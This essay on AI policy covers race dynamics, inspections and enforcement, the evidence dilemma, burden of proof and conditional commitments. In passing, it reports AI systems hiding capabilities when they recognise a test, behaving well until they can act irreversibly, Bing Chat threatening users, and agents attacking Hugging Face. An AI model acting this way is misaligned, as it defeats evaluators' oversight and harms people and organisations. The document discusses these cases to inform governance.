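Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) is the most direct application of the assurance game to AI. It responds to proposals that the United States build superintelligence through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. A commission advising Congress recommended such a programme for artificial general intelligence in November 2024. The case for a crash programme assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

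Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be self-defeating. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia might attack American data centres before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could also make it easier for a crisis over Taiwan to turn into war.

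Even a country that avoided an attack might lose control of the system, and a system able to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the country that built it. The prospect of a decisive advantage makes racing attractive, but superintelligence would give one only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up. The danger would be greatest in that case, because its builders would have little time to make it safe. If they did control it, the few people in charge could use it against their own courts and voters.

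Katzke and Futerman therefore think that the United States and China would each prefer that nobody built superintelligence. Each would race only because it expected the other to, and moderately reliable inspections could be enough to reassure them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Their co-author Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but readers can check the mathematics themselves.

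How much trust a country needs before it holds back depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one that does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A country should then hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that the other will. But they also say that a government would regard being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If we change the 0 to −10 to reflect that, the required chance rises to 58%, and inspections would have to be far more convincing.

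Katzke and Futerman give another example that works against their conclusion. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, with results that the United States considers equally bad. The United States will then build it. Katzke and Futerman reply, correctly, that an agreement could reduce that 20%, but governments would have to reach one first.

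Governments may also be racing for better factories and drones, or for a general lead in technology, aims that Katzke and Futerman set aside as different from a race to superintelligence. A country that expects AI to bring only gradual advantages has less reason to fear a rival's breakthrough, but it may also see little reason to stop. Their argument is strong against people who want a crash programme but weaker against a government that simply wants its companies to stay ahead.

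### What rivals should know about each other

Models of AI races differ on whether more information makes a race safer, as it should if mistrust drives the race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by neglecting safety. The danger rose as the teams knew more about one another's abilities, and even about their own. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win, but one that knows the race is close may take a risk to win it.

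Fudenberg and Koh describe *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, as a study of how much competitors invest in safety when their abilities differ and they have incomplete information about one another. This matters for designing inspections, because an inspector who checks whether a rival is behaving safely may also learn how close that rival is to winning. A laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests that this information could give competitors who discover they are behind a reason to take more risks.

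One objection to applying these results is that information about a company's abilities differs from information about its conduct. A company could learn that its rival has stopped training new models without learning how good the existing ones are. It also matters whether a company can respond to what it learns. Armstrong and his colleagues had each team choose its level of safety only once, but in *Racing to Ruin*, companies see when a rival stops and can then stop too, which makes it much safer to stop first.

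Racing until disaster can become a stable outcome if competitors learn too slowly that one of them has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that companies find it harder to keep a safe pace when they can hide new models until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before others react. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to disclose the models they use internally as well as the ones they sell.

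But faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company may suspect that the other will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, so both may wait. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

### Checking and punishing

Inspections can partly replace a shared belief in catastrophe, which suggests that not everyone has to agree on the danger first. Suppose the two developers in the earlier example agree to hold back, but one of them cheats. With probability *d*, inspectors catch it early enough for the other to start racing too, so the cheater gets a payoff of 1 instead of 5. Cheating is then no better than holding back if *d* is at least 0.5 − 5*p*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe as the developers see it. If both put that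 chance at 5%, inspectors need to catch one cheater in four. If neither believes in the catastrophe, catching one in two is enough.

Inspections can reveal too much, however. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to detect cheating but not enough to threaten the inspected country's security. This is easiest when the forbidden activity looks different from ordinary business and is separate from the rest of the economy.

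Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and a country could keep military systems in other buildings. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further evidence. They admit that inspections would become harder if developers could train across many sites or with much less computing power.

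A more immediate problem is that a company may approach superintelligence by improving products it already sells. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. One likely reason is that inspectors could check compliance with those treaties by counting missiles.

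Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 proposed research on ways for governments to check a developer's test results and safeguards without exposing its secrets, Noema reported. They also wanted experts from several countries to build these methods and try to break them together, since nobody will rely on a method that only a rival has tested. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 also asked for tools that don't yet exist.

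Published plans could supply some of the missing information. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. Each would know what to expect of the others, and could lose a deposit if it didn't act as promised. He acknowledges that companies have reason to resist, because a vague plan leaves them more room to bargain.

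Enforcement, such as the deposit, can do more than inspections alone. In the game, a fine of more than 2 on any developer that races makes holding back the best choice at every level of risk, whatever the other developer does, so the developers don't need to trust each other. A national government could impose such a fine on companies under its own law, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China.

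Countries can still penalize others for staying outside an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Once most countries had joined, the rest had more to lose from the restrictions than to gain by producing the chemicals. The scientists in Venice suggested a similar approach for AI, making access to markets depend on compliance with global standards. This would be difficult to use against the United States, because countries that shut out American AI would lose some of the best systems.

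Other proposals rely on threats. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and by the AI Futures Project, on how the United States and China might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Such a threat might deter a secret project, but a mistaken accusation could start a war, which the agreement was partly meant to prevent.

Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement, because no rational government would want to race if it trusted the others even moderately. This argument holds only while each government believes in the danger. A new president who thinks the danger is a hoax would see the gain from racing alone and ignore the catastrophe, but inspectors or a fine would still give him a reason to hold back.

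## Deciding how much agreement to wait for

Governments could spend years negotiating inspections and fines, so if they start only once everyone agrees about the danger, they may finish too late. But some measures need less agreement than others. While experts are still arguing, a minister could defend a rule that makes companies report accidents, because it costs little and the next government could repeal it. She would need far more support for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development.

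### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The United Nations panel warns that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make important decisions. Its members add that governing under uncertainty is normal, but that mistakes with AI are not always reversible.

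Neither group tells governments how to choose. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged" and left policymakers to judge how cautious to be. This makes sense, because scientists can estimate how soon better evidence will arrive, but they have no special authority to decide how much people should give up to avoid a catastrophe.

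David Collingridge described a more general form of the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. Once the harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people worried about exhaust fumes, they had built suburbs around driving. According to UN News, António Guterres made a similar point about AI in July 2026, warning governments that they and their citizens would have less influence over AI the longer it developed without common rules.

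Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For AI, this often favours restraint. A government that stops a company from publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can allow publication a year later, but nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public. Restraint can also become hard to reverse if companies or officials come to benefit from it.

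### How far AI moves between two reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for May 2027, ten months after the preliminary one. If the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will be about 2.7 to 5.7 times as great by then (2^(10/7) to 2^(10/4)). A delegate who read in July 2026 about systems that could do four-hour tasks would be discussing systems that could do tasks of 11 to 23 hours.

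Laws usually take longer than reports. If a government took two years to pass a law and bring it into force, the length would grow by a factor of 11 to 64 in the meantime.

These figures assume that the trend continues. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow by 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. A system that can do tasks five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous, so the calculation shows how out of date the evidence could be but not how much the risk will have grown.

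The UN panel's members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They suggest testing models in realistic environments, developing ways to see what is happening inside them, and monitoring them after release. These steps should bring some evidence sooner. But the members warn that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, so better testing might not give a clear answer.

### When waiting is worth it

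Suppose that acting now costs 1 and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 50, and that there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. The government can act now or wait for decisive evidence. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real and the evidence arrives in time, the government acts then and pays 1. If the evidence arrives too late, the country loses 50.

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real and *t* the chance that evidence of a real danger comes too late. The average loss from waiting is *p* × [(1 − *t*) × 1 + *t* × 50], or *p*(1 + 49*t*). The loss from acting now is 1 whether or not the danger is real. Waiting therefore has the smaller average loss as long as *t* is below (1/*p* − 1)/49.

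| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of late evidence is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | No limit, so waiting is always cheaper |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |

More agreement is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If everyone accepts a 50% chance that the evidence will come too late, acting now has a lower expected loss for anyone who puts the danger above about 4%. Experts who put it at 5% and 20% therefore don't have to settle their dispute before the government acts.

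Agreement matters more when some people's estimates are much lower. The median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance. At that estimate, waiting is better however late the evidence comes, unless a catastrophe would do more than about 263 times as much harm as acting.

Many people would say human extinction is far more than 263 times as bad as the cost of prevention. If we raise the loss from 50 to 1,000, the limit at a 5% danger falls from 39% to about 2%. A sceptic can fairly object that a large enough imagined loss would justify acting on almost any danger, however unlikely. The calculation shows which numbers the two sides would have to defend, but it can't settle that objection.

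It also assumes that early action works. Suppose early action prevents the catastrophe only half the time because nobody yet knows what to do, while action based on decisive evidence always works if it comes in time. If the danger is 5%, acting now costs 1 plus a 2.5% chance of losing 50, for an expected cost of 2.25. Waiting has a lower expected cost unless the chance that the evidence comes too late exceeds about 90%. A government acting alone faces a similar problem, because it may bear the full cost while companies in other countries carry on.

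The calculation also leaves out options between doing nothing and acting fully, such as spending money to get evidence sooner. If the chance of danger is 5%, reducing the chance of late evidence by ten percentage points lowers the average cost of waiting by 0.245, or about a quarter of the cost of full action. Spending up to that much on better tests and reporting would therefore be worthwhile even for a government that had decided to wait.

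### Does the evidence have to come first?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Several of the state's members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and said that rules for AI should rest on empirical evidence.

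*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued a few days before the veto that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. Its best argument is that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. For example, American and European rules used the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide which models to cover, but Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for the thresholds. Lawmakers who choose a poor threshold may burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Even so, the group expected much riskier models soon and wanted an early-warning system as quickly as possible.

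The strongest point in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), is that governments may not get the evidence they need simply by waiting for it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because opponents could use the documents in court. A government that won't require disclosure until it has evidence may wait forever if companies hold that evidence.

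Casper and colleagues also warn against being reassured by a good safety record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in January 1986. Even if each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be 63%. Similarly, both worried and sceptical researchers would have expected AI to cause no mass casualties by 2024, so the absence of any was weak evidence for either side.

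Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures, including registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, Britain and Canada each had only one of the 15, a government AI institute.

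They also question the other side's motives, pointing out that five of the 17 authors had ties to AI companies that their paper did not disclose. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had delayed regulation by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. But a call for more evidence can be sound even if companies have abused it, and Bommasani's co-authors included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims.

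The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group called for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers. They also acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much evidence governments need before they impose binding limits, and neither gives a precise standard. It would make sense to require more evidence for more burdensome measures, and less where evidence is more likely to arrive late.

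Process rules have drawbacks too. A small developer may struggle to produce documents that a large one can leave to its lawyers, and safety researchers who write reports for regulators have less time for research. Officials may also learn little from the paperwork they collect. The UN panel found that over 40 types of AI governance instruments already exist and that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

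California eventually adopted an approach that both sides could largely support. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends using modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53. He could do so without deciding how likely a catastrophe was, because the law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

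### Measures that sceptics would also want

Before experts agree, governments can fund measures that would be worth their cost even if AI posed no extreme risk. A hospital that secures its computers is safer from ordinary criminals as well as from AI agents. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop someone who learned from a textbook how to make a pathogen. Bommasani and colleagues support strengthening society's defences while scientists continue to study the risks.

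However, measures that everyone supports often don't restrict anyone. Better security would make it harder for an AI system to spread between computers, but it wouldn't stop a company from building a system it couldn't control. A government that adopts only such measures may believe it has dealt with extreme risk when it has mainly dealt with fraud and burglary. These measures are a sensible place to start, but people who put the danger at 20% will reasonably want more.

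### Promises with a trigger

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated sign of danger appears. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a particular AI ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer compared this to the "if-then commitments" that Holden Karnofsky and others had developed, in which a company promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability.

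For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, it won't release the model until outside experts have confirmed that the safeguards work. Suppose keeping this promise would cost $100 million if a model reached that ability. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of that happening expects the promise to cost $2 million. Someone who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost $60 million, but thinks the protection is worth far more. They can both support the promise without agreeing on whether or when a model will reach that ability.

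Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety plans in 2025. There is some evidence that companies act on these plans. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Acting when a company can't rule out a danger is safer than waiting for proof, but it will also produce more false alarms.

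A trigger should leave enough time to respond. If the length of tasks a model can do doubles every four months and a company tests every six months, that length can almost triple between tests. A company that expects danger at a certain task length should therefore set its trigger at about a third of that length, or test more often. The trigger also needs a named test, an independent tester and a fixed consequence. "Clear evidence of loss of control" would be a poor trigger because people would argue about whether the evidence was clear. By contrast, operators of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods, close it when forecast water levels meet set criteria, and don't have to persuade the public of the risk each time.

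The UN panel notes that AI companies define their own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Companies can also change these thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its plan, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a company that fears losing to less careful rivals, but it means one careless company could weaken the others' promises. A law could apply the same thresholds to all of them. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements, although most remain voluntary.

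### Making developers prove safety

Conditional commitments don't help if the danger arrives without meeting their conditions. A government can protect against this by requiring developers to show that a system is acceptably safe before they train or release it. The 2025 Superintelligence Statement goes further by asking for broad scientific consensus on safety.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose developers want to release 100 systems, two of which are dangerous. Tests clear 70 but are inconclusive for the other 30, which include both dangerous ones. If regulators have to prove danger, all 30 go ahead. If developers have to prove safety, regulators hold back all 30, including 28 harmless ones. Holding back 28 harmless systems would be a large sacrifice to prevent two minor data leaks, but a small one to prevent two catastrophes.

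The night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at the company that made its rocket boosters warned that cold weather might stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them. The company's head of engineering later testified that he and his colleagues had felt they had to prove the launch would fail, and couldn't. If they had needed to prove that the seals would work, the same evidence would have delayed the launch.

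Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, shows the benefits of the opposite rule. American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, held up approval from 1960 because she found the manufacturer's evidence inadequate. More than 10,000 children were born with defects worldwide, but very few of them in the United States.

A rule requiring proof of safety is harder to apply to AI because nobody has an accepted way to prove that a very capable system will stay under control. Demanding strong proof would amount to a ban, and accepting weak proof would add little protection. The rule also burdens developers even if the danger never appears, because they have to produce evidence for every system it covers, while a conditional commitment mostly costs money only when something triggers it. The rule therefore makes most sense for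 a small number of the most capable systems, and for people who agree that the worst outcome would be terrible even if they disagree about how likely it is.

### What acting early can cost

A bad early rule can last for decades. In 1865 Britain's Parliament required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and it kept that requirement for light vehicles until 1896. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that early choices can shape a technology long afterwards. AI rules based on computing power already carry this risk. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, including by letting them use more computing power when they answer. A threshold that counts only the computing power used in training could therefore miss some of the most capable systems. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by giving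 a rule an expiry date or letting regulators update the threshold, though companies will then lobby the regulators.

Delaying AI development can also lead to deaths. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and that over three million researchers use AlphaFold's predicted protein structures. Both are specialised systems, so limits on the most capable general-purpose models wouldn't necessarily affect them. But those models might speed up medical research too.

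If a year's delay caused 100,000 deaths by postponing treatments, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000 (100,000 divided by 8 billion). But nobody can show that a given delay would reduce the risk by even that much, and a delay could increase the risk if more careless developers used the time to catch up.

People who raise an alarm may lose credibility if nothing happens. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. The company released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have cited the episode ever since as an example of exaggerated fear. The delay itself did little harm. OpenAI could have limited the damage to its reputation by stating at the start what evidence would lead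 it to release the model.

Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software before the year 2000, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. If governments restrained AI and no catastrophe happened, many voters would conclude that there had never been a danger, and researchers might be unable to prove them wrong.

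### Waiting for a warning incident

Some people expect governments to act only after an AI system causes serious but recoverable harm. This expectation has some basis, since governments tightened drug laws after thalidomide. But a strategy that relies on such an incident works only if the incident comes before the catastrophe, people draw the right lesson from it, and governments respond with good laws. Even if each of these has an independent 60% chance, the chance of all three is only about 22%. Unless other evidence arrived in time, the chance of acting too late would be 78%, twice the 39% limit at a 5% danger.

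The incident may never come. A system that can recognise tests may behave well until it can do something irreversible, and small failures may not become known outside the company where they happen. Engineers can also fix each visible fault without removing its cause. A long run of minor problems fixed this way might then persuade people that every problem can be fixed.

People may also explain an incident away. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei called for slower progress, while Hugging Face's co-founder called for more open models. Neither response was unreasonable. Most incidents have several causes, including poor security and careless management, so people can usually find one that fits what they already believed. Experts could make this harder by agreeing in advance on what they would expect to see if loss of control were becoming more likely, and what they would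 expect if it weren't.

An incident that frightens people may lead to poor laws. After Japan's Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut down eight of its 17 reactors within months and decided to close the rest by 2022. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because power companies burned more fossil fuels. A frightened government could make a similar mistake with AI by banning a visible product, such as public chatbots, while companies continued to develop more dangerous systems for their own use.

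Governments are more likely to respond well to a crisis if they have prepared for it. When news of thalidomide alarmed Americans in 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years investigating the drug industry and had a bill before Congress. Legislators strengthened it and passed it within months. People who can't win a vote on AI today can still draft a bill, test it with companies and critics, and work out what kind of incident would justify passing it.
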